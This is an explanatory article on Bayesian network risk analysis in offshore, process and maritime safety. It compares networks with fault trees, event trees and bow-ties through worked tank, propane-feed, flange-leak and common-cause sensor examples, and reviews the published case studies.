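# Bayesian network risk analysis in offshore, chemical process and maritime safety

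## What is a Bayesian network, and why did safety engineers look beyond fault trees and bow-ties?

A Bayesian network (BN) is a graph of uncertain variables. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to their effects, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend on the states of its direct causes. Once the tables are filled in, a computer can calculate probabilities for any variable, either forwards from causes to an accident or backwards from an accident to its probable causes. Many marine papers call this a "Bayesian belief network".

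Safety researchers in the offshore, chemical process and shipping industries began using BNs in about 2000. Engineers already had diagrams for quantitative risk analysis (QRA), mainly the fault tree, the event tree and the bow-tie. QRA estimates how often accidents happen at an installation or in an activity and how much harm they do. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the fault tree in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of over 150 papers. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) still describes fault and event trees as the standard approach in many engineering sectors.

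### One tank, three diagrams

Suppose operators fill a petrol tank from a pipeline. The example and all its numbers are illustrative. A gauge shows the tank level in the control room, and an operator closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. The operator also compares the volume delivered with the space that was left in the tank before filling, to catch a gauge that reads low. If the level still passes the safe maximum, an alarm sounds and the operator has a few minutes to stop the pump. If the pump keeps running, an automatic shutdown closes a second valve.

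The volume check, the alarm with the operator's response, and the automatic shutdown are all safety barriers. A safety barrier is any equipment, procedure or action meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Engineers rate a barrier by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the probability that it does not work when needed. A shutdown with a PFD of 0.02 fails two of every hundred times it is needed. The safety standard IEC 61508 defines this measure for systems that seldom have to act, according to Ansys' software documentation page *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*.

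A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, the "top event", and traces it back to combinations of basic failures. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, the top event "level too high" occurs if the inlet valve sticks open, OR if the gauge reads low AND the volume check misses the error. If the gauge reads low in 0.02 of fillings and the check misses such an error with probability 0.10, the AND gate gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. If the valve sticks in 0.003 of fillings, the OR gate gives 0.002 + 0.003, minus a tiny overlap for fillings in which both happen, which comes to 0.004994, or about one filling in 200.

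An event tree works forward in time, from an initiating event through the success or failure of successive barriers to the possible outcomes. Here the initiating event is the high level. The first fork is the alarm and the operator's response, with a PFD of 0.10, and the second is the shutdown, with a PFD of 0.02. The tank overflows only if both fail, so the probability of an overflow is 0.004994 × 0.10 × 0.02, or roughly one in 100,000 fillings.

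A bow-tie joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right, and here they meet at the high level. It has barriers on both sides. The volume check on the left helps prevent the high level, and the alarm and shutdown on the right stop a high level from becoming a spill.

### The same tank as a network

The BN version has seven nodes. Five are root nodes, which have no causes in the model: the gauge reads low (G), the volume check would miss a gauge error (C), the inlet valve sticks open (V), the alarm and operator fail to stop the flow (A), and the shutdown fails (S). Arrows run from G, C and V to a node for high level (H), and from H, A and S to a node for overflow (O). A node's direct causes are called its "parents".

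Each root node needs only a plain probability. Every other node needs a conditional probability table (CPT), which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. H has three parents with two states each, so its CPT has eight rows. The probability of a high level is 0 in the row where the gauge reads low, the check would catch the error and the valve works. It is 1 in the row where the only fault is a stuck valve.

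The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of states, through a single product:

P(X1, ..., Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × P(X2 | parents of X2) × ... × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

For the tank this becomes

P(G, C, V, H, A, S, O) = P(G) P(C) P(V) P(H | G, C, V) P(A) P(S) P(O | H, A, S)

Seven two-state variables have 128 joint states, and an analyst with no knowledge of the structure would have to supply 127 probabilities. Here five are enough, because the tables for H and O contain only zeros and ones. The reduction comes from the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from the gauge to the alarm means assuming that a faulty gauge has no bearing on whether the alarm works. If both take their signal from the same sensor, that assumption is false and the network needs the arrow.

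The forward prediction adds up the joint probabilities of all the combinations in which the tank overflows. The total is 0.000009988, the figure that the bow-tie gave. For a backward diagnosis, suppose that the tank has overflowed and the investigators want to know how probable it is that the valve stuck. Bayes' rule gives

P(V | O) = P(O | V) × P(V) / P(O)

If the valve has stuck, the level is certainly too high and an overflow requires only the two barrier failures, so P(O | V) = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. Then P(V | O) = 0.002 × 0.003 / 0.000009988, or about 0.60. Here 0.003 is the prior, the probability before considering the evidence, and 0.60 is the posterior, the probability afterwards. The same calculation for each root node gives the following illustrative values.

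| Event in one filling | Prior | Posterior after an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge reads low | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Volume check would miss a gauge error | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Inlet valve sticks open | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| Alarm and operator fail to stop the flow | 0.10 | 1 |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.02 | 1 |

The valve is the least likely of the five to fail during an ordinary filling. After an overflow, however, it is a more likely cause than the gauge, because a gauge error can cause an overflow only if the volume check also misses it.

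So far the network contains only what was in the bow-tie. An analyst can now add a node for whether the shutdown's periodic test is overdue, with an arrow to S. If the test is overdue a quarter of the time, and the shutdown's PFD is 0.01 when the test is up to date and 0.05 when it is overdue, the average PFD is still 0.02 and the overall overflow probability does not change. But a manager who knows that the test is overdue can enter that fact, and the overflow probability rises to about one in 40,000 fillings. After an overflow, the probability that the test was overdue rises from 0.25 to 0.625. An analyst could also get the one in 40,000 from a bow-tie by entering a new PFD by hand, but the network includes the reason for the change and supports inference in both directions, from the test to the overflow and from the overflow to the test.

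Unnikrishnan, Shrihari and Siddiqui, in *Application of Bayesian Methods to Event Trees with Case Studies*, did much the same with a tank of their own, also with numbers chosen for illustration. Starting from a high level, their event tree and their BN both gave an overflow probability of 7.12 per cent. They then added two nodes, one for whether staff test the shutdown valve on schedule and one for the type of level sensor. With testing on schedule and a radar sensor in place of a float, the figure fell to 2.19 per cent. (The improved probabilities in their text work out nearer to 2.5 per cent, a slip that leaves the point intact.)

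### From gates to tables

The tank's conversion follows a general method. Bobbio, Portinale and colleagues (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees*, showed that any fault tree maps directly into a BN. Each basic failure becomes a root node, and each gate becomes a node with a deterministic CPT, which contains only zeros and ones. The output of an AND gate fails with probability 1 if all its parents have failed, and with probability 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, one failed parent is enough, and a voting gate needs at least k failures out of n. A component that appears at several places in the tree becomes a single node with several arrows leaving it. Software can fill in the tables from the type of gate, so the analyst doesn't have to supply any new numbers.

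Converting a fault tree to a BN with the same inputs does not change the top-event probability, because both encode the same logic. Khakzad Rostami (2012), in *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches*, a doctoral thesis on process plants, checked this on a control system that feeds propane to a scrubbing column. Both methods gave a malfunction probability of 0.2720. So when a published BN gives a different risk estimate from the tree it replaced, the difference comes from something the analyst changed, such as an added dependence or a revised probability.

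The immediate benefit of converting a fault tree to a Bayesian network is diagnosis. The clearest early demonstration is *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013), a 1999 conference paper that went online in 2013. It analyses an industrial controller with three parallel channels that acts on their majority vote. The probability that the controller had failed after 400,000 hours of operation was 0.22. Before any evidence was entered, a digital input unit was slightly more likely to have failed than a digital output unit (0.106 against 0.093). Once the analyst entered a failure of the whole system, the output unit became the more likely to have failed (0.204 against 0.172), because the input side has more redundancy and its faults bring the system down less often. A maintenance crew that relied on the prior probabilities would therefore have checked the input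 unit first, although the output unit was more likely to be faulty. Portinale and Bobbio concede that fault-tree analysis could in principle also produce posterior probabilities for combinations of failures, though the tools usually left them out.

### Where ordinary trees fell short

If converting a tree to a Bayesian network does not by itself change the risk estimate, engineers needed another reason to switch. Most of the reasons in the literature concern things that ordinary trees represent badly.

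An event in an ordinary fault tree has either occurred or not, but real equipment can fail in several ways with different results. A valve can jam open or jam shut, and a power supply can go dead or send out a surge. Portinale and Bobbio gave each power supply in their controller three states (working, over-voltage and dead). In their model, an over-voltage in one supply knocked out a processor with probability two-thirds, and an over-voltage in both did so with probability 0.89. In a two-state tree, the analyst has to split such a component into separate events and then add a non-standard gate to stop them from occurring together.

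Shared causes are a separate problem, because the usual calculation multiplies the probabilities of basic events as though they were independent. This gives too low a risk when one cause can disable several barriers (a common-cause failure). A standard fault tree can include a shared cause that the analyst has spotted. As Ruijters and Stoelinga explain, the analyst adds it as a basic event and connects it through an OR gate to every component it affects. Khakzad Rostami's claim that standard fault trees are unsuitable for systems with such failures is therefore too strong. The method works less well for partial dependence, where a condition such as cold weather makes several failures more likely but none of them certain. One technique in Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey gives the correct result by replacing a group of n dependent events with 2^n − 1 independent ones, which means 1,023 for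 a group of ten.

Analysts also often fill a tree with generic failure rates and don't update them as the plant ages, the crew changes and near misses accumulate. Bayesian updating can remedy this, with or without a BN. Khakzad Rostami lists several studies that applied Bayes' rule to the barrier probabilities of an ordinary event tree. A BN makes the updating routine and uses each new fact to revise the probabilities of all the variables that depend on it.

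Human and organisational conditions fit gate logic worst of all. A gate means that if certain failures occur, another is certain to follow. Fatigue, thin staffing or a poor handover between shifts only make an error more likely, and most tired operators still answer the alarm. In a BN, "workload" can be a parent of "operator responds", with a CPT that gives the probability of a response at each level of workload. Because no gate determines those probabilities, somebody has to supply them, and each added two-state parent doubles the table's length. A node with six such parents has 64 rows.

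Several of these complaints apply only to standard fault trees, which specialists continued to extend as BNs spread. Dynamic fault trees handle spare parts and failures that matter only in a certain order. Other variants in the 2015 survey allow for repair, components with more than two states, dependent events and uncertain probabilities. Some have "noisy" gates, which act with a probability below 1, and these trees differ little from BNs. But many of the extensions handle only one or two of the difficulties, and an analyst often has to translate the tree into another kind of model before calculating anything.

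Tolo and Andrews offer a current method for handling dependence within fault trees. The analyst models each group of interdependent events separately, in a small model suited to it, and feeds the resulting joint probabilities back into the tree, which otherwise keeps its familiar format. Without such a method, analysts and regulators commonly fall back on cautious assumptions when a tree cannot represent a dependence, and nobody then knows how cautious the final figure is. It may be high enough to waste money, or it may still be too low. Because fault trees can be extended in this way, the main argument for a BN is that it can cover equipment, people and working conditions together with one graph and one rule of calculation. That is worth the effort where working conditions drive the risk, but worth much less where an installation consists of well-understood, nearly independent hardware.

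### How the method reached the three industries

Bayesian statistics entered risk assessment in the late 1970s, well before BNs did. By the late 1990s reliability engineers were trying BNs on small technical systems. Torres-Toledano and Sucar started from reliability block diagrams in 1998. Bobbio, Portinale and colleagues compared BNs with fault trees in *Comparing fault trees and bayesian networks for dependability analysis* (1999), which became a much-cited journal article two years later. Bearfield and Marsh extended the idea to event trees in 2005, with a train derailment as their case. In the process industry, Khakzad Rostami and his supervisors at Memorial University of Newfoundland published the propane comparison in 2011 and a method for converting whole bow-ties in 2012. His thesis also applied the method to blowouts in offshore deepwater drilling. Shipping researchers began building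 networks for collision and grounding in the early 2000s, often with no fault tree to convert. The main uncertainty in these accidents is whether the people on the bridge notice the danger and turn in time.

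## What changed when plant and offshore analysts used a Bayesian network instead of a tree?

When a study reports that a BN did better than a tree, the gain may come from the calculation, from more realistic assumptions, or from the ability to trace a failure back to its cause. Authors often credit the network with all three. The published tables in the best-known comparison from the process industry contain enough numbers to separate the three effects.

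### A propane feed with and without an alarm

*Safety analysis in process facilities* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2011) compares a fault tree and a BN for the propane feed system mentioned earlier, which Khakzad Rostami also covers in his thesis. An automatic valve controls the pressure in a scrubbing column. The valve, its actuator, a relay, a controller and a pressure transmitter must all work, and the probability that at least one fails is 0.7326. If one does, an operator should close a manual valve. This backup fails if the operator does not act or the manual valve jams, which has a probability of 0.3713. The feed system malfunctions only if both the automatic control and the backup fail, so the probability of a malfunction is 0.7326 × 0.3713 = 0.2720. A real plant could hardly run with failure probabilities this high, but they are good enough for comparing the two methods.

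The fault tree and the BN gave this same figure, as they must with the same inputs, and both showed that the same repairs would help most. Eliminating operator failures would cut the malfunction probability to 0.102, and eliminating jams in the manual valve would cut it to 0.198.

Khakzad and his supervisors then changed the model. The operator now closed the manual valve only in response to an alarm, which had three states: it could stay silent, sound correctly after the automatic valve had failed, or sound falsely while the automatic valve was working. The operator always failed to act when the alarm was silent, and failed 7 per cent of the time after a false alarm and 1 per cent of the time after a correct one. They chose these values so that the operator's overall failure probability stayed at 0.2696. Even so, the malfunction probability fell from 0.2720 to about 0.115. (The thesis also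 gives 0.1179 in one place, but its tables support 0.115.)

The probability fell because the new model assumed that most of the operator's failures happened when they did no harm. According to the tables, about 95 per cent of them occurred while the automatic valve was working, the alarm was silent and nobody needed the manual valve. When the automatic valve failed, the operator failed to act only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent in the first model.

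An ordinary fault tree can include that assumption too. The analyst replaces the event "operator fails" with an OR gate over two events: the alarm stays silent after the automatic valve fails (about 0.01), and the operator ignores a correct alarm (0.01). The gate gives about 0.02, and the tree gives a malfunction probability of 0.115, the same as the BN. The analyst can leave out the false alarm because it occurs only when the automatic valve is working, so it cannot contribute to a malfunction. This example, from Khakzad and colleagues, does not support their claim that fault trees cannot handle dependent failures or variables with several states.

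The new assumption also changed the diagnosis.

| Failure | Prior | Posterior after a malfunction, no alarm in the model | Posterior after a malfunction, alarm in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic valve, mechanical fault | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Operator does not close the manual valve | 0.270 | 0.726 | 0.127 |
| Manual valve jams | 0.139 | 0.375 | 0.891 |

After a malfunction, a manager using the first model would look at the operators, while one using the second would look at the manual valve. The BN software makes diagnosis more convenient by calculating all these posteriors at once, but in this small system an analyst with a fault tree could get the same figures one at a time from Bayes' rule. For the manual valve in the second model, the calculation is 0.7326 × 0.1393 / 0.115, or about 0.89.

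### Barriers that start but do not stop the fire

In *Application of Bayesian Networks to Quantitative Assessment of Safety Barriers’ Performance*, Villa and Cozzani (2016) converted an event tree for lightning striking a storage tank of flammable liquid into a Bayesian network. If the strike does not perforate the tank, two barriers can deal with a fire: an extinguisher at the seal around the tank's rim, and a foam system for a fire across the whole surface. Villa and Cozzani concluded that the two methods were equally able to analyse the accident.

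They also changed the measure of barrier performance. Analysts usually count only the PFD. But a foam system can discharge as designed and still not put out the fire. Villa and Cozzani therefore combined the PFD with the barrier's effectiveness, which is the probability that it succeeds once it has started:

P(barrier fails) = PFD + (1 − PFD) × (1 − effectiveness)

The analysts set effectiveness at 0.95 for both barriers, which raised the foam system's failure probability from 0.007 to 0.057 and the extinguisher's from 0.024 to 0.073. The probability of a full-surface fire came to about 0.0002, roughly 25 times the 0.000008 that the same inputs would give with the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) alone.

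The BN made this formula easy to apply, but Landucci and colleagues had proposed it the year before as part of an event-tree method. The increase in estimated risk therefore came entirely from the richer assumption, and an event tree with the new failure probabilities would have produced the same increase.

The assumption also made a more useful diagnosis possible. In 58.8 per cent of full-surface fires, the most probable explanation was that both barriers had started and neither had been effective. A model with only PFDs does not include this outcome, so investigators using it would look only for equipment that did not start. More frequent testing can reveal a pump that won't start but does little to help when a system delivers too little foam.

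### Closing a blowout preventer

A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves on top of a well. If oil or gas starts to escape, its rams close around or across the drill pipe to seal the well. The preventer at the Macondo well failed to do this in the 2010 blowout. *Application of Bayesian Networks in Quantitative Risk Assessment of Subsea Blowout Preventer* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2013) estimated the probability that the rams of a preventer on the seabed would fail to close when needed, known as the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

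They started from a flow chart of the closing operation and turned it directly into a BN. Next they sorted the conditions that affect each step into human, hardware, software, mechanical and hydraulic factors, built a small network for each factor, and joined these networks to the main one. Mechanical and hydraulic factors had the largest effect on the result. Human factors came next, and software and hardware had almost none. ("Hardware" here is a separate category from the mechanical and hydraulic parts.)

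Cai and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see how far the result moved. It agreed with this ranking, but this is weak support because both results come from the same model. They also checked the network against three axioms about how its outputs should respond to changes in its inputs, and claimed only that this partially validated the model. Such a check can expose a mistake in the tables, but it cannot show whether real blowout preventers fail in these proportions.

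Human factors rank in the middle for closing the rams, a short operation near the end of an accident that depends heavily on valves, seals and hydraulic pressure. Perez and Tan, in *Accident Precursor Probabilistic Method (APPM) for Modeling and Assessing Risk*, cite an estimate that human failures account for 70 per cent of offshore accidents, but that figure covers whole accidents. Before anyone tries to close the rams, the crew may already have misjudged the pressure in the well or missed the signs that it was flowing, so a model of the whole accident could rank human factors much higher.

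The network came from a flow chart, so there was no original tree to compare it with. In *Bayesian network modelling of an offshore electrical generation system*, Loughney and Wang similarly began with a diagram of the sequence of events after a component fails. Analysts can therefore build a BN without a tree, but studies like these cannot show whether a tree would have given a different answer.

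### From time pressure to a hydrocarbon leak

Offshore crews regularly open pipes and vessels for inspection or maintenance, and a badly reassembled joint can leak oil or gas when production restarts. The chance of such an error depends on local conditions such as workload and training, which safety researchers call risk influencing factors. Conventional quantitative risk analyses (QRAs) mostly described a typical installation and were little help to a manager deciding, for example, whether to extend a maintenance shutdown to relieve pressure on the crew.

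Norwegian researchers addressed this first in the Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis project (BORA). *Operational risk analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007) describes the general method, which drew on case studies with ConocoPhillips Norge and Statoil. The researchers sorted the events that can start a leak into six groups: technical degradation, human actions that leave a hidden fault, human actions that release hydrocarbons immediately, process disturbances, design errors and external events. Analysts draw the barriers against each event and begin with industry-average failure probabilities. They then adjust these averages by weighting each risk influencing factor for its importance and scoring its condition on the platform. Sklet, Vinnem and Aven (2006) judged the method useful for studying how barriers and working conditions affect leak frequency in their own platform study,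 *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (BORA-Release)*.

*Generalized methodology for operational risk analysis of offshore installations* (Vinnem, Seljelid and colleagues, 2009) explains that BORA, which was not a Bayesian network, combined event trees and fault trees with influence diagrams. These diagrams show which working conditions affect which failures.

Hybrid causal logic, which its developers first applied to aviation, also keeps the trees but adds a BN that represents the working conditions and supplies probabilities to the trees' basic events. Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009), in *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method in offshore*, adapted it to the oil and gas industry and worked through one of BORA's examples. A technician reassembles a flange, the bolted rim that joins two pipes, after an inspection. If the technician fits it wrongly, three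 barriers can catch the error before start-up: the technician's own check, a third party's check, and a leak test. Each barrier has its own fault tree. A check can fail because the work programme does not require it, nobody carries it out, or the person doing it misses the fault.

Time pressure affects several of these events. Røed and colleagues grade each factor from a (much better than the reference standard) to f (unacceptable), and take c as average. To get the probability of a human error, they adjust a base probability with BORA's method:

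P(error) = base probability × (w1 × Q1 + w2 × Q2 + ...)

Each w is a factor's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each Q is a multiplier for the factor's grade. By default it is 0.1 for grade a, 1 for grade c, 7 for grade e and 10 for grade f.

In this illustrative example, time pressure has a weight of 0.5 in each of three human tasks: fitting the flange, the technician's check and the third-party check. All other factors are average. If time pressure worsens from c to e, an error in each task becomes 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4 times as likely. The leak test is unaffected.

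| Event | Average time pressure (c) | Severe time pressure (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Technician fits the flange wrongly | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Technician's own check misses the error | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Third-party check misses the error | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Leak test misses the error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hydrocarbon leak at start-up | 0.00000025 | 0.000016 |

Time pressure makes the original mistake more likely and weakens two of the barriers meant to catch it, so a fourfold increase in the probability of each human error makes the leak 64 times as likely.

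If the analyst knows the time pressure on a particular job, an ordinary tree with the adjusted probabilities gives the right answer. BORA works this way because it treats the condition of each factor as known. But if the analyst knows only that time pressure is severe on one job in five, the correct leak probability is the average over both kinds of job, 0.8 × 0.00000025 + 0.2 × 0.000016, or about one in 290,000. Averaging each error probability first and then entering the averages in the tree gives about one in 980,000. That is too low by a factor of more than three, because the calculation leaves out the tendency of the errors to occur on the same jobs. This is why Røed and colleagues warn that analysts cannot get an exact result by calculating the BN and the trees separately. Hybrid causal logic has its own algorithms that keep track of the shared factors.

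### Adding managers and different kinds of error

Risk_OMT extended BORA in two ways. It added a second level of factors, for management, above the conditions on the job (Vatn, 2011, *Risk_OMT*). In the flange example, "management of tasks" would influence time pressure, which would in turn influence the technician. Risk_OMT also treats the conditions themselves as uncertain, so a poor score from interviews or a survey makes severe time pressure more likely but not certain.

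The model distinguishes failing to carry out a task from carrying it out badly, and divides the second kind of failure into mistakes, slips and violations. A technician who misunderstands the tightening procedure makes a mistake. One who understands it but overlooks a bolt makes a slip, and one who knowingly takes a shortcut commits a violation. Each has its own network of influencing factors, since training that prevents a mistake may do little to prevent a deliberate shortcut. Analysts can also give extra weight to combinations of bad conditions, such as severe time pressure together with poor documentation.

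Risk_OMT exists in two versions. One translates the fault and event trees into a single BN that also includes the working conditions. The hybrid version keeps the trees and uses the BN only for the working conditions. It calculates an average probability for each basic event and passes it to the trees. Using only these averages would lose the link between errors with a shared cause, so Vatn adds a separate probability that one human failure will follow another. This probability starts at 0.05, triples if the same crew does both tasks, and is divided by three if different crews do them. Stress, complexity and how close together the tasks are in time also change it.

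Researchers have since applied similar ideas to blowouts. In *Offshore Drilling Blowout Risk Model*, Perez, Dalu and colleagues found that most of the blowout studies they reviewed were generic and relied on accident databases without adjusting them for the well or rig. Their hybrid model keeps the bow-tie and adds a graph of human and organisational factors. Analysts judge these factors from indicators a company can observe, such as the share of the crew trained for high-pressure, high-temperature wells. Perez and Tan instead used a BN as the framework for the whole calculation. Both teams demonstrated their models on theoretical examples. Perez and Tan also report that researchers who tried Risk_OMT on drilling in 2016 thought it might need more empirical validation before it could be a practical tool.

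### Would a more detailed tree have done as well?

For the propane system and the storage tank, a more detailed tree would have given the same risk estimates. In both cases the analysts changed an assumption, and they could have made the same change in a tree by adding a few events or revising probabilities. The BN made the new assumption easy to add and the diagnosis quick to calculate.

The objection is weaker for the offshore leak models. It still holds in principle, since an analyst could run the flange tree once for average time pressure and once for severe time pressure, and take the weighted average. But ten uncertain factors with six grades each have about 60 million combinations, and each would need its own run. A BN handles them in one model, using the missing arrows to avoid working through every combination. It can also work backwards, from a leak to the working conditions that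 probably contributed to it. A BN is therefore most useful in practice where several uncertain conditions each affect several barriers.

The added detail requires numbers that link working conditions to errors, and many of these come from default multipliers and expert judgements. Røed and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes considerable resources and simplifies a good deal. If the multiplier for severe time pressure in the flange example were 3 instead of 7, each error would become only twice as likely, and the leak 8 times as likely instead of 64. Exact calculation doesn't correct a poor multiplier, so a detailed model of working conditions can be less accurate than a plain tree based on good leak statistics.

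Analysts can therefore build hybrids, keeping trees for equipment with good failure data and using a BN to supply the probabilities that depend on people and working conditions. In *Bayesian Networks in DNV*, a review for the Norwegian risk-management and ship-classification company, Næss and Hanea (2013) also suggested introducing BNs gradually, starting with individual probabilities for which analysts have no historical data and only rough estimates. They were less sure about rebuilding an entire QRA as a BN, warning that this would require a large research project, which might show that the existing method was good enough.

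## How do Bayesian networks treat one cause that disables several safety systems?

Many barriers on a platform or in a process plant are safety instrumented systems, such as the automatic shutdown on the petrol tank. Each system has sensors that measure pressure, level or gas, a logic solver that compares the readings with set limits, and final elements, usually valves, that bring the plant to a safe state. A sensor or valve can fail without anyone noticing, so designers often install two or three where one would do. This duplication is called redundancy, and each duplicate that can do the job alone is called a channel.

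Redundant channels help only to the extent that they fail independently. A common-cause failure can disable all of them at once, much as time pressure weakened several checks on the same flange. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a field study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) divide a shared cause into a root cause, such as a systematic calibration error, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that root cause. One example of a coupling factor is having the same operator calibrate every level transmitter on a vessel.

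### How much does a second sensor add?

A shutdown system might have two identical sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown. The failure rate λ is how often a sensor develops a dangerous fault that stays hidden until a test or a real emergency. The test interval τ is the time between tests. At time t after a test, the probability that a given sensor has failed is about λt. If the two sensors fail independently, the probability that both have failed is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the test interval.

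The beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in 1975, adds the shared failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each sensor's failures strikes the other sensor as well. On average these failures leave the pair disabled for half a test interval, so they add βλτ/2. The average PFD of the pair is then

PFD ≈ (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen also multiply the first term by (1 − β)², which makes little difference when β is small. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) reproduces the fuller formula from IEC 61508, which accounts for repair time and for faults that the equipment detects itself.

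Suppose a pair of sensors has a λ of two failures per million hours and a τ of one year (8,760 hours). A single sensor then has an average PFD of 0.0088.

| β | PFD of the pair | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 86 times |
| 0.05 | 0.00054 | 16 times |
| 0.15 | 0.0014 | 6 times |

Even at β = 0.05, shared failures account for about four-fifths of the pair's PFD. If an analyst misestimates β, the estimated benefit of the second sensor will therefore be off by nearly the same proportion.

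### Where do beta factors come from?

The beta-factor model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), which gives generic beta values of roughly 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed equipment. Beta can be higher for components that share their environment, design or maintenance.

Many analysts get their value of β from a checklist. Humphreys proposed one in 1987 that scores eight factors, including physical separation, similarity, procedures and training. The worst score on all eight gives a β of 30 per cent. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a later version of this checklist for nuclear plants. The checklist in IEC 61508 has 37 yes-or-no questions and gives a β of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic solvers and 1 to 10 per cent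 for sensors and final elements. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of its questions are ambiguous and its scores unexplained. Correcting one or two weaknesses in a plant may also leave β unchanged, so the checklist gives managers little reason to correct them.

The standard beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, although in practice it often disables only some. SINTEF's PDS method, widely used in the Norwegian oil industry, changes the model for groups of three or more channels. In *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain that PDS defines β for a pair of channels and multiplies the shared-cause term by a factor C, which depends on how many channels the system needs. With three channels, C is 0.5 if any one is enough and 2.0 if the system needs two.

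Until recently, the oil industry's values for β came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge and colleagues therefore reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations with the plants' staff. They suggested values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in SINTEF's 2013 handbook. The handbook's next edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated its β values using this study. For the illustrative pair above, raising β from 0.05 to 0.15 multiplies the PFD by 2.6.

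The new values are better grounded than the old ones but still uncertain. Among 346 level transmitters, the team found 54 dangerous hidden failures, 13 of which came from three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Three standard formulas gave β values of 24, 13 and 18 per cent, and the team chose 15 per cent. The 18 per cent figure is based on assumed groups of nine transmitters, because the records did not show which ones worked together. With groups of 20, the same formula would give 7 per cent. Estimates also vary widely between plants. For shutdown valves, they ranged from 5 per cent at one installation to 40 per cent at another.

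### One miscalibration, two sensors

A beta factor gives only the share of failures that have a common cause, whereas a BN can include the cause itself as a node. In the following illustrative network, the node "miscalibration" is the parent of two level sensors. It is true if the last round of calibration introduced an error, which has a probability of 0.02. A small error may not make a sensor fail, so each sensor fails with probability 0.30 if there was a miscalibration and 0.004 otherwise. Given the state of the calibration, the sensors fail independently.

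The probability that a particular sensor fails is

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.004 = 0.0099

and the probability that both fail is

0.02 × 0.30² + 0.98 × 0.004² = 0.0018

An analyst who treated the sensors as independent would square 0.0099 and get 0.0001, which is 18 times too low. The beta-factor model is more accurate, but its result depends on β. At a single moment, rather than averaged over a test interval, it gives β × 0.0099 + ((1 − β) × 0.0099)².

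| Model | Probability that both sensors fail |
|---|---|
| Independent sensors | 0.00010 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.05 | 0.00058 |
| BN with miscalibration | 0.00182 |
| Beta factor, β = 0.18 | 0.00185 |

The value of 0.18 comes from the network. If a technician finds that one sensor has failed, the probability of a miscalibration rises from 0.02 to 0.60, and the probability that the other sensor has failed rises from 0.0099 to 0.18. This last probability is almost exactly what β measures, which is how often the failure of one sensor comes with the failure of the other. With β = 0.18, the older model gives nearly the same joint probability as the BN, so the low result at β = 0.05 comes from a poor input.

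Reliability engineers were also already familiar with this network's structure. In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, shocks hit a system at random and each channel then fails with a fixed probability. Here miscalibration is the shock, and each sensor then fails with a probability of 0.30. Ordinary fault trees can also include specific causes. Rausand and Lundteigen draw one in which two pressure sensors fail together because somebody miscalibrated them or because solids plugged their common connection to the pipe. In that tree, miscalibration always disables both sensors. To represent the 0.30, an analyst would have to calculate the tree with and without miscalibration and take a weighted average of the results, as for the flange.

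### What can an analyst do once the cause has a node?

Plant staff can observe a cause directly. Suppose an inspector checks the calibration of the two level sensors. The probability that both fail drops to 0.000016 if the calibration is correct, but is 0.09, more than 5,000 times as high, if it is wrong. A β of 0.18 averages over these two situations, so an engineer who has only β cannot use the inspector's finding without modelling calibration.

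The shared cause also affects which remedy looks best. Suppose the plant buys better sensors, which fail half as often when correctly calibrated (0.002 instead of 0.004). In the BN, the probability that both fail falls only from 0.00182 to 0.00180, because nearly all double failures come from miscalibration. Halving the chance of a miscalibration instead would lower it to 0.00092. An analyst who used the beta-factor model and kept β at 0.18 would wrongly estimate that the new sensors cut the probability of a double failure by a fifth. β depends on both independent and shared failures, so when independent failures become rarer, shared failures make up a larger fraction of those that remain, and the analyst has to estimate β again.

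The results differ most when one cause affects different kinds of barrier. Analysts normally assign β within a group of similar components, such as the level sensors on a tank. But the technicians who calibrate those sensors may use the same faulty procedure on a nearby gas detector, meant to raise the alarm if the tank overflows. If the detector fails with probability 0.20 after a miscalibration and 0.01 otherwise, its overall failure probability is 0.0138. Multiplying this by the correct probability that both level sensors fail gives 0.000025 for the failure of all three devices. The BN gives 0.00036, about 14 times as much. The multiplication gives too low a result even with an accurate β for the level sensors, because it omits the cause they share with the gas detector.

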